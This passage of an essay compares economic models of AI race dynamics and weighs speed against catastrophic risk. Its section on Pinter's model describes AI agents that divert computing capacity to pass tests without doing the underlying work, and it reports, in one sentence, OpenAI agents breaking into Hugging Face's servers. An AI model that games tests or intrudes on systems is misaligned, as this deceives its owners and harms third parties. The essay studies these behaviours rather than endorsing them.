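The finding about the number of firms is less secure than the finding that rivalry is dangerous. One of the three economists reached the opposite conclusion on the number of firms a year earlier, using a different model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every firm releases a product and competes for customers. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but if any firm exceeds some unknown limit, it causes a catastrophe for all. A single developer would be more careful than competing ones. Among competing firms, however, recklessness is greatest when there are two, and each additional rival makes the industry more cautious.

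The numbers are striking even for firms that dread a catastrophe. Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe, and that the market rewards small advantages, so that a product 1 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. In one of Polborn's examples, where the danger rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions, the safest equilibrium then has these chances of catastrophe:

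| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 21% |

With ten firms, a slightly stronger product seldom changes who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each firm as before. If the market were much less sensitive, so that a firm with the same 1 percent advantage won only 50.7 percent of the time, the risk with two firms would be about 7 percent.

The two models disagree partly because they treat danger differently. In Polborn's model, all the products are on the market at once, and the least restricted one determines the danger to everyone. In the race-to-AGI model, only the first firm to reach AGI matters, and additional firms make it less likely that a careful one will get there first. Real AI development has features of both. Merging five AI companies into two would seem safer under one model and more dangerous under the other, so neither is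 a good enough basis for deciding how many firms there should be.

Polborn also finds that the outcome depends only on the firm that cares least about safety. Firms that care more end up with the same loose restrictions, since they would lose customers by holding back alone and wouldn't lower the risk.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) looks at the last stage of a race, when two countries could each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. The argument would also apply to firms in the same position.

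Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deploying it, and p the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe costs each player D, whoever deployed the system. If the system works, the player that waited gets a share S of its value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

Going first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Waiting: S(1 − p)V − pD

A player wants to go first as soon as going first pays more than waiting. To find that point, set the two payoffs equal:

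(1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I = S(1 − p)V − pD.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, pD, is on both sides and cancels:

(1 − S)(1 − p)V − I = S(1 − p)V.

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − p)].

This threshold doesn't contain D, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile. Going first has a positive expected payoff only if

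V > (I + pD) / [(1 − S)(1 − p)],

and this threshold rises with D. Between the two thresholds, a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

Suppose that deployment costs $0.1 trillion, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the player that waits gets nothing. For different values of D, the thresholds are:

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Players deploy once V exceeds | Deploying is profitable only if V exceeds |
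|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| $200 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $22 trillion |

In the middle row, a player that deploys a system worth $1 trillion can expect to lose $1.2 trillion. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it can expect to lose $2 trillion. So it deploys, even though both players would be better off if neither did.

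Tan correctly describes the region as widening when the catastrophe gets worse, but this is easy to misread as saying that players deploy earlier. In this version of the model, players behave exactly as before when D is larger, but more of what they do is a mistake.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy also fears retaliation. The damage from nuclear war then lowers only the payoff from attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. In Tan's AI race, waiting gives no such protection, because the rival's system could cause the same catastrophe.

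The incentive to race grows if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer believes its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 15 percent chance. With D at $20 trillion, going first would seem to save it $1 trillion in expected losses. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the system were commercially worthless. In this case, a larger catastrophe does speed up the race. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. It could be sound for a developer that really is safer and can't stop its rival. But both rivals may believe they are safer and feel a duty to go first, though at most one of them can be right.

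Tan would change the payoffs by making the deploying player put up money it could lose, or guaranteeing the other player a share of the prize.

The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is open to doubt. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think. But sharing the prize wouldn't necessarily remove Tan's region. With a $20 trillion loss and the other numbers unchanged, the region would disappear only if the player that waited received about 49 percent of the system's value. The outcome depends much more on what the rival would do if a player waited.

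### Whether one firm's restraint would make a difference

The case for racing in all these models is that rivals will create the danger anyway. A firm that abstains gives up the prize but remains almost as exposed to the catastrophe. This holds only if the firm's restraint has little effect on the total risk.

Tan's model builds this in. The payoff from waiting assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so the opponent's acceleration is a given. But a real player can't be sure of it. Suppose the rival deploys with probability r if the first player waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys. With S at zero, waiting then has an expected payoff of −r × pD, and deploying is better only if

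(1 − p)V − I > (1 − r) × pD.

The catastrophe drops out of a player's decision only when r, the chance it assigns to its rival deploying anyway, is exactly 1. In the example with a $1 trillion system and a $20 trillion loss, a player should deploy only if r is above 60 percent. If the loss is $200 trillion, r has to be above 96 percent. A worse catastrophe can therefore restrain the players, unless each is nearly certain that the other will deploy. Sharing the prize has a similar effect. If the player that waits gets 40 percent of the system's value, the threshold rises from 60 to 95 percent even with the $20 trillion loss.

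The comparison between going first and waiting also leaves out the effect of delay. Tan assumes that safety research makes a system less dangerous over time, but gives both players' systems the same deployment date. If the rival would instead deploy a year later, and research in the meantime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, waiting would cost the player an expected $1 trillion and deploying now would cost it $1.2 trillion, so it should wait even though it is certain to lose the race.

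How much one AI company could reduce the risk by holding back depends on where the danger comes from. If only the most advanced system is dangerous and several companies are close to building it, one company's withdrawal changes very little. Withdrawal matters more if each company's systems add their own risk. With three companies at 1 percent a month each, as in the earlier example, one company's withdrawal would cut the chance of catastrophe over a year from about 30 to about 21 percent. If that company were worth $1 trillion, withdrawing would reduce its own expected loss by roughly $90 billion, possibly much less than the prize. The leading company probably has the most influence, because no other company can reach its level immediately.

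Rivals may also respond to what a company does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well, so a firm that races would be causing part of the danger it regards as inevitable. The commitment result in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is the same effect in reverse. An executive who says that others will build superintelligence anyway may be right, but saying so also gives them a reason to hurry.

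The first atomic bomb shows how wrong such a belief about a rival can be. Polborn recounts that in 1942 some American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, thought at first that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. The project went on after calculations put the chance at slightly under three in a million, a precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy". The Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Hitler had heard a similar warning, and it contributed to his decision not to pursue a bomb.

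## The view that shared danger can restrain self-interested firms

A firm may be wrong to expect its rivals to go ahead anyway, and firms that watch each other for years have time to find out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that care only about profit could keep AI to a safe pace without government help if the danger is great enough, and they give a formula for how great it has to be.

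### A race in which firms can change speed

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which represents either the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms can't influence.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once that firm moves above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard never falls as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

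e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, which leaves danger as the only reason to slow down.

If both firms pace, they advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they have to live with the hazard. Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ and that firms discount future profits at rate r. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth:

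Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm whose rival races no matter what has a harder choice. By slowing down it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and it gets nothing back from a slower rival. If it is ahead, it does escape the hazard for a while, but that is worth the sacrifice only when λ is above (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs create three regions:

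| Hazard | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising one.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so the firms could either both pace or both race. If the firms are level, each gets 0.4 per dollar of initial profit when both pace and 0.345 when both race.

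Neither firm can secure the better outcome alone. Suppose that one firm stands exactly at the safety level with a lead of 0.1 over its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety, it faces no danger, but the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does then:

| The leader's choice | What follows | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The rival catches up and both pace | 0.370 |
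| Race | Both race forever | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | The rival catches up and both race | 0.3396 |

(The 0.370 is not in the paper but follows from its formulas.) A leader that is sure its rival will always race therefore races too. But it would lose only 1.5 percent by slowing down if the rival kept racing, and it would gain 7 percent if the rival then paced. Slowing down is the better choice if the leader thinks the chance of the rival pacing in response is more than about one in six.

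Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of doubt in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each firm thinks its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### How great the danger has to be

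The time units in the paper's case don't correspond to months or years, so this invented example uses years. Racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year, and pacing makes them grow by 10 percent (α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 1/2). Firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. With these numbers, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent a year.

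| Hazard | Outcome | Longest pause that level firms would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | Both race | None |
| 12% a year | Both race or both pace | 7 months |
| 20% a year | Both race or both pace | 2 years |
| 35% a year | Both pace | 3 years |

When the risk of disaster is 9 percent a year, the chance of one within ten years is about 59 percent, and the firms still race. The game is again Deadlock, because each firm earns more when both race than when both pace. Self-interest starts to restrain these firms only when the risk is far above what the public would accept.

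The cutoffs also rise with the growth that firms would give up. If racing made profits grow by 60 percent a year, firms would pace only if the hazard were at least 30 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so firms in a boom may have much more to lose by slowing down than in the example.

The last column of the table applies when firms have already moved ahead of safety. They would have to pause until safety caught up, while their existing systems remained dangerous. At a hazard of 12 percent, they would accept this only if safety needed less than about seven months to catch up. Otherwise they would keep racing, even in the equilibrium where they pace once they are safe, and they would become harder to persuade to stop the longer they raced.

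Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that advance no faster than safety give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 10 to 5 percent a year, and firms facing a 9 percent hazard could pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that patience also helps. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from safety, even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, because racing firms then pull away from safety slowly and the danger builds slowly too.

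Firms can enforce pacing by threatening that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing at every capability level they would reach.

Cooperation between firms isn't always safe for the public, either. Fudenberg and Koh find cases between the two cutoffs in which the firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. During its turn, a firm's profit grows fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the danger. The 12 and 20 percent rows of the example meet the condition for this. Two firms that trusted each other completely might therefore choose to take turns, exposing the public to a danger that pacing would avoid.

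### What firms can't see

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, before the firm deploys it. Profits and danger both come from deployed models. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race in secret for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

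If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails regardless of the lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. In the invented example, the longest tolerable lag is eight months at a hazard of 12 percent and 3.6 years at 20 percent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag because the danger alone is enough to deter a secret sprint.

Firms could thus gain from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, who would follow a company's internal research and report on it. This would shorten or remove the lag.

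*Racing to Ruin* finds that more openness can discourage firms from stopping early. A firm that can quickly see that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first and enjoy a larger lead in the meantime. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, though further improvement restores it. Partial transparency could therefore do harm, but the model doesn't establish where real firms are on that scale.

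### Why a larger catastrophe deters firms in one model and not in another

In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a player deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher probability of catastrophe can lead firms that would otherwise race to hold back. The results differ partly because Tan varies the size of the loss and keeps its probability fixed, while Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability and assume that the loss is always the firms' future profits. A higher probability delays deployment in Tan's model too, because it makes the prize less likely. In the earlier example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 50 percent would raise the value at which players deploy from $0.11 trillion to $0.2 trillion.

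More importantly, the models differ on whether waiting lowers the risk. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival's system is equally likely to cause the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable firm, so a leader that slows to the safety level removes the danger until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the danger doesn't return.

Without that effect, the other model gives Tan's result. Suppose that firms A and B are level and that B will race whatever A does. If A slows down, B moves ahead of safety just as fast as before. A loses profit and is no safer, so its best reply is to race, however high the hazard. Above the upper cutoff, however, B's plan isn't believable, because B would gain by slowing down if it ever got ahead. Tan excludes this possibility by taking the rival's acceleration as given. The paper contrasts this with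 a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can still choose whether to start a race, and they cooperate if a catastrophe would be bad enough.

The models also differ in whether a player can respond to its rival. Tan's game ends when someone deploys, so nobody can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can slow down today and speed up tomorrow if its rival doesn't follow, so it loses little by trying restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, rational firms stop even though they can never resume, provided that each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If monitoring is slow or unreliable, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium again. Restraint therefore requires enough time to see a dangerous move and respond before it becomes final.

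Tan expects monitoring to help only for part of the race. A leader that can confirm its rival is years away from deployment has time to work on safety. Near the end, monitoring could cause a rush, because a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the AI industry of 2026, where companies release one system after another, rivals follow within months, and a lead brings more profit without ending the competition. But their model has no final prize. If a company came to believe that its next system would put it permanently out of rivals' reach, Tan's model would describe its choice better, and the threat that rivals would race in return would no longer deter it. Companies that expect the competition to end this way may also find it harder to trust each other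 now.

Both models have only two players, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, everyone knows the exact safety level. Real firms disagree about how far alignment research has got, so one could speed up while sincerely believing it was still pacing, and its rivals might take this for cheating. In Gan's model, which has three labs, restraint by a single lab doesn't slow the race, because the others gain as much from speed as before.

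### Which harms buyers will pay to avoid

Customers could restrain AI companies even if rivals don't. Their influence depends on who pays when something goes wrong.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such a mistake damages the agency's reputation, so it will pay for a safer model or do extra safety training itself. The supplier benefits because it can charge more for a safer model. These incentives apply to faults such as abusive language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, where more training data makes accidents rarer and each one harms the buyer.

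Competition among the agencies increases this spending, generally beyond what would maximize the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The supplier, however, may spend too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If bargaining gives the supplier half of each saving, it gets back only $5 million, so it skips the training, even though the supplier and the agencies together would have gained $4 million. The agencies would be willing to cover the $1 million shortfall as a group, but each negotiates its own fee.

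Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Buyers would probably do little to reduce these risks, because one agency's choice of model or one person's subscription hardly changes the danger.

Misaligned systems can also cost their owners money before any catastrophe. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes firms whose AI agents divert part of their computing capacity to something the owner didn't ask for, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. The agents pursue the firm's profit as well as the test score.

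Prices discourage this diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. Since the agents partly care about profit, they have a stronger reason to do useful work.

Danger weakens this effect. In Pinter's model, diversion raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income, including profits, but leaves the agents' test scores intact. An agent that expects the loss therefore has less reason to work for profit. As a result, the same economy can end up with very different levels of diversion. In a deliberately extreme example, where the loss destroys 99 percent of income, agents may divert 3 percent of capacity, with about a 14 percent chance of the loss, or 87 percent, with about a 99 percent chance.

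Investors take the possible loss into account when they value a company, but each treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because one company's investment hardly changes it. They therefore build too much AI capacity. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. Even if share prices fell whenever the danger rose, a single company would have little reason to reduce the danger.

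The result can reverse in an economy with more than one industry. If producers of electronic devices install more AI, software may become scarcer and more expensive, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, people gain from more AI investment in devices and less in software. The model is an argument against leaving investment to the market, but it doesn't imply that every industry should invest less in AI.

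Owners in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to cheat. More verification alone may not make people better off, because the extra useful work raises wages, which weakens the pressure from prices. But people would gain if all firms moved a little money from new AI capacity to verification. This argument is similar to the one for pacing, and it also requires firms to act together.

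To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible inputs and collected twelve sets of answers about software firms. The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss (one that destroys at least 5 percent of output) is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent a year. Two of the more pessimistic scenarios imply chances of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and AI models' opinions about the danger of AI are weak evidence. Still, the calculations suggest that price discipline might be enough at today's levels of risk but fail at higher ones.

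Much of the harm from misaligned agents is worse than a bad chatbot answer but falls short of a catastrophe. For example, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers. OpenAI's customers have little reason to pay to prevent such attacks unless they expect to be the next target or to share the blame.

### The race to the top

AI companies also compete for researchers, who know much more about safety than most customers. Dario Amodei considers this competition one of the forces that can spread good practices through the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the process a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then push its competitors to adopt it.

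Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public reports on risk can improve outside oversight.

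Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom and calls that danger "very real", but he thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. He stresses that a race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company can't easily ignore what they want. Replacing a pool of sought-after candidates is harder than replacing one engineer who resigns in protest. However, the essay's evidence is Amodei's own account of hiring, without a count of the practices that spread or a comparison with what competitors would have done anyway. Practices should also spread more easily when they don't put a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company loses little by publishing a safety method, but if it delays its best model by six months to win over recruits,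 it may lose customers and perhaps other recruits who want to work on the most capable systems.

Amodei also describes "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careful company that advances capabilities faster than safety creates danger in the process, and slowing down afterwards gives only temporary relief unless its rival slows down too.

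Amodei says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. A company in second place would do less to push the frontier forward. Whether the extra influence that comes with leading is worth the extra speed depends on how strongly competitors respond to a good example, which nobody has measured.

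## The view that delay costs the public more than speed does

When firms decide how fast to develop AI, they ignore benefits to other people as well as harms. Opponents of a slowdown argue that these benefits outweigh the harms, and that firms without competitors would therefore develop AI too slowly.

### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus. He measured how much of the productivity gains in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 went to innovators as extra profit and how much went to buyers through lower prices. Innovators kept about 7 percent at first, and their share shrank as their advantage wore off. Overall they kept about 2.2 percent, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* At that rate, $1 trillion of profit from AI would come with about $45 trillion of total benefits, and society's limit in the break-even example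 would rise from 0.6 to 1.3 percent.

The 2.2 percent figure may not fit frontier AI. It is an average over half a century of innovations, many of which competitors could copy cheaply. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which should let them keep more of the benefits, although rivals that catch up within months push prices down. Investors probably expect AI companies to keep a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept only 2.2 percent, their combined value of about $3.5 trillion would imply benefits of around $160 trillion, more than five years of US output. Nordhaus made a similar calculation for the dot-com boom and found that the rise of about $6 trillion in technology shares between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those firms could keep 90 percent of the gains.

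### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth directly against extinction. In the simplest version, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. (Jones made up the risk for illustration.) Society should stop when another year costs as much as it brings:

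v × 1% = 10%.

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. Another year of AI therefore costs 6 percent of consumption and adds 10 percent, so society should start. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

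How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With c as consumption relative to today's, two common assumptions give:

| Assumption about well-being | v | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Well-being has a ceiling | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |

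If the risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1, another year would bring a 12 percent loss and a 10 percent gain, so society should never start under either assumption.

The best argument for accepting extinction risk is medical, because longer lives change the answer much more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If well-being has a ceiling, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for this AI, and only 7.1 percent even for one that made consumption infinite. But if the AI raised growth to 10 percent and also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would be 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, and extinction would also take away years of life.

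Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones says may be the better choice.

### How speed could lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divide risk in much the same way as Gan. State risk builds up for as long as society stays at a dangerous stage of technology, such as one where many people can engineer a pathogen and nobody can quickly make a vaccine. Passing through that stage sooner reduces this risk. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and rising slowly, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

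Transition risk comes with each step forward, and the effect of speed then depends on how the hazard responds to it. Suppose a certain stretch of progress has a 9.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at today's speed. If society goes twice as fast, it spends half as long on that stretch:

| Effect of doubling the speed on the yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe over the stretch |
|---|---|
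| No change (pure state risk) | 4.9% |
| It doubles | 9.5% |
| It quadruples | 18.1% |

In the middle row, each step is equally dangerous at any speed, so hurrying only makes the danger arrive sooner. The last row applies if hurried steps are more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to study one model before they train the next. People who want to pace AI development mostly have something like this last case in mind.

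Wealth is another reason for speed. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may first rise with technology and then fall, and faster growth brings the fall sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

The argument about state risk assumes that all technologies speed up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which the dangerous technology speeds up but safety progresses at its own pace. In that example, acceleration makes a catastrophe certain. This resembles the AI race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can move faster than safety research but can't speed it up. The argument about wealth also assumes that governments eventually respond well to danger.

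Both arguments are much stronger against stopping forever than against slowing down for a while. Stopping forever would leave society exposed to its existing dangers indefinitely, while a two-year delay would add two years of exposure. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

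### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. An average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. With x as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

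(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching at once with never launching. Bostrom gets less extreme results when people can wait for safer systems. In his timing models, waiting exposes everyone to a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, while safety research gradually reduces the danger of a launch. If that danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth every year, the best time to launch is about seven years away, when the danger is just under 10 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, the best time to launch is immediately.

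Bostrom generally favors moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects researchers to learn fastest during that pause because they can test the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programs or to less careful countries, or let computing power accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. He doesn't draw a policy recommendation from the models.

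The surgery analogy leaves out consent, since whoever launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, since the old and the sick would benefit from an earlier launch than the young and healthy would. A person's age doesn't determine their view, though. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, at 58, calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

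Public arguments for speed are often simpler than the models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change and that extinction is only one remote possibility among many. His blog, Marginal Revolution, recommended the newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper in a 2025 post titled *Existential Risk and Growth*. The newsletter Faster, Please! went further and discussed their work in an article titled *AI acceleration* and subtitled "the solution to AI risk".

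That goes beyond what Trammell and Aschenbrenner found, since in their models speed can also raise the risk. They mention Andreessen among the critics of heavy AI regulation and say their paper doesn't support these critics if they think society should never give up much for safety. In their model, growth lowers the total risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### The case for adopting a risky technology slowly

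Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fast-growing technologies. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the new technology is safe. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend the technology to others as confidence grows.

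More surprisingly, a technology that promises faster growth can call for slower adoption. Suppose that a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology, growing at 1 percent, and would produce $120 billion with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology does $240 billion of damage a year, rising with its output, and there is an even chance that the sector can't give it up. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the model's formula gives these limits:

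| Growth of the new technology | Highest yearly chance of disaster at which to adopt |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.62% |
| 3% | 0.47% |
| 4% | 0.28% |

A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its value lies far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of it. Both effects favor delay. But faster growth also widens the new technology's advantage over the old one, which favors adopting it sooner, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that this effect can outweigh the other two in the early years.

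A firm that bore only half the damage would adopt the technology whenever the chance of disaster was below 1.6 percent a year, at every growth rate in the table. Acemoglu and Lensman would close this gap by setting different taxes for different sectors, or by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

Their result depends on people learning about the danger just by waiting. If some faults show up only in use, slow adoption also slows learning, and society may learn little from a long delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from waiting and from use. They find that regulators who don't know what a firm has learned, or how much harm it ignores, can best protect the public by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can then learn from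 use without committing society to the technology all at once.

### What the public loses by waiting

Most delayed benefits of AI still arrive, whereas a catastrophe would destroy them for good. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, higher incomes that come a year late lose about 3 percent of their value. Suppose a year of safety work could cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent. The delay would be worthwhile even if a catastrophe destroyed only the benefits of AI. Since it could also kill everyone, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify the delay.

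People who die during the delay are an exception, because a later cure can't help them. This is the strongest argument that opponents of a slowdown have. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's population. If every life counts equally, the deaths caused by a year's delay are at most equal to the expected deaths from a 0.76 percentage point increase in the chance of extinction. The true number is probably lower, because even a superintelligence couldn't prevent every death from its first day, and doctors could keep using existing AI while companies slowed work on its successors.

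Bostrom's models assume that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. This gives the right average lifespan, but it places many deaths in the next few years that would actually happen in old age, so a short delay looks much more harmful than it would at the actual death rate of 0.76 percent. At that rate, the best wait in the earlier example would rise from seven years to around twelve.

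If the risk is 5 to 10 percent, as many researchers think, safety work would have to remove roughly 8 to 15 percent of that risk in a year to justify a year's delay for people alive today. Nobody knows whether it can. The case for waiting is weak if researchers have little useful work to do in the extra time, and it gets weaker the longer the delay lasts. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because they would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a short delay.

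### What this implies for competing firms

If the public loses more from delay than from speed, competition partly corrects firms' weak incentive to launch early. Suppose launching a system a month earlier is worth $100 billion to the public and costs the firm $10 billion. A firm that keeps 2.2 percent of the benefit would gain only $2.2 billion, so without rivals it wouldn't launch early. If the earlier launch also won it $15 billion of business from a competitor, it would, and the public would benefit.

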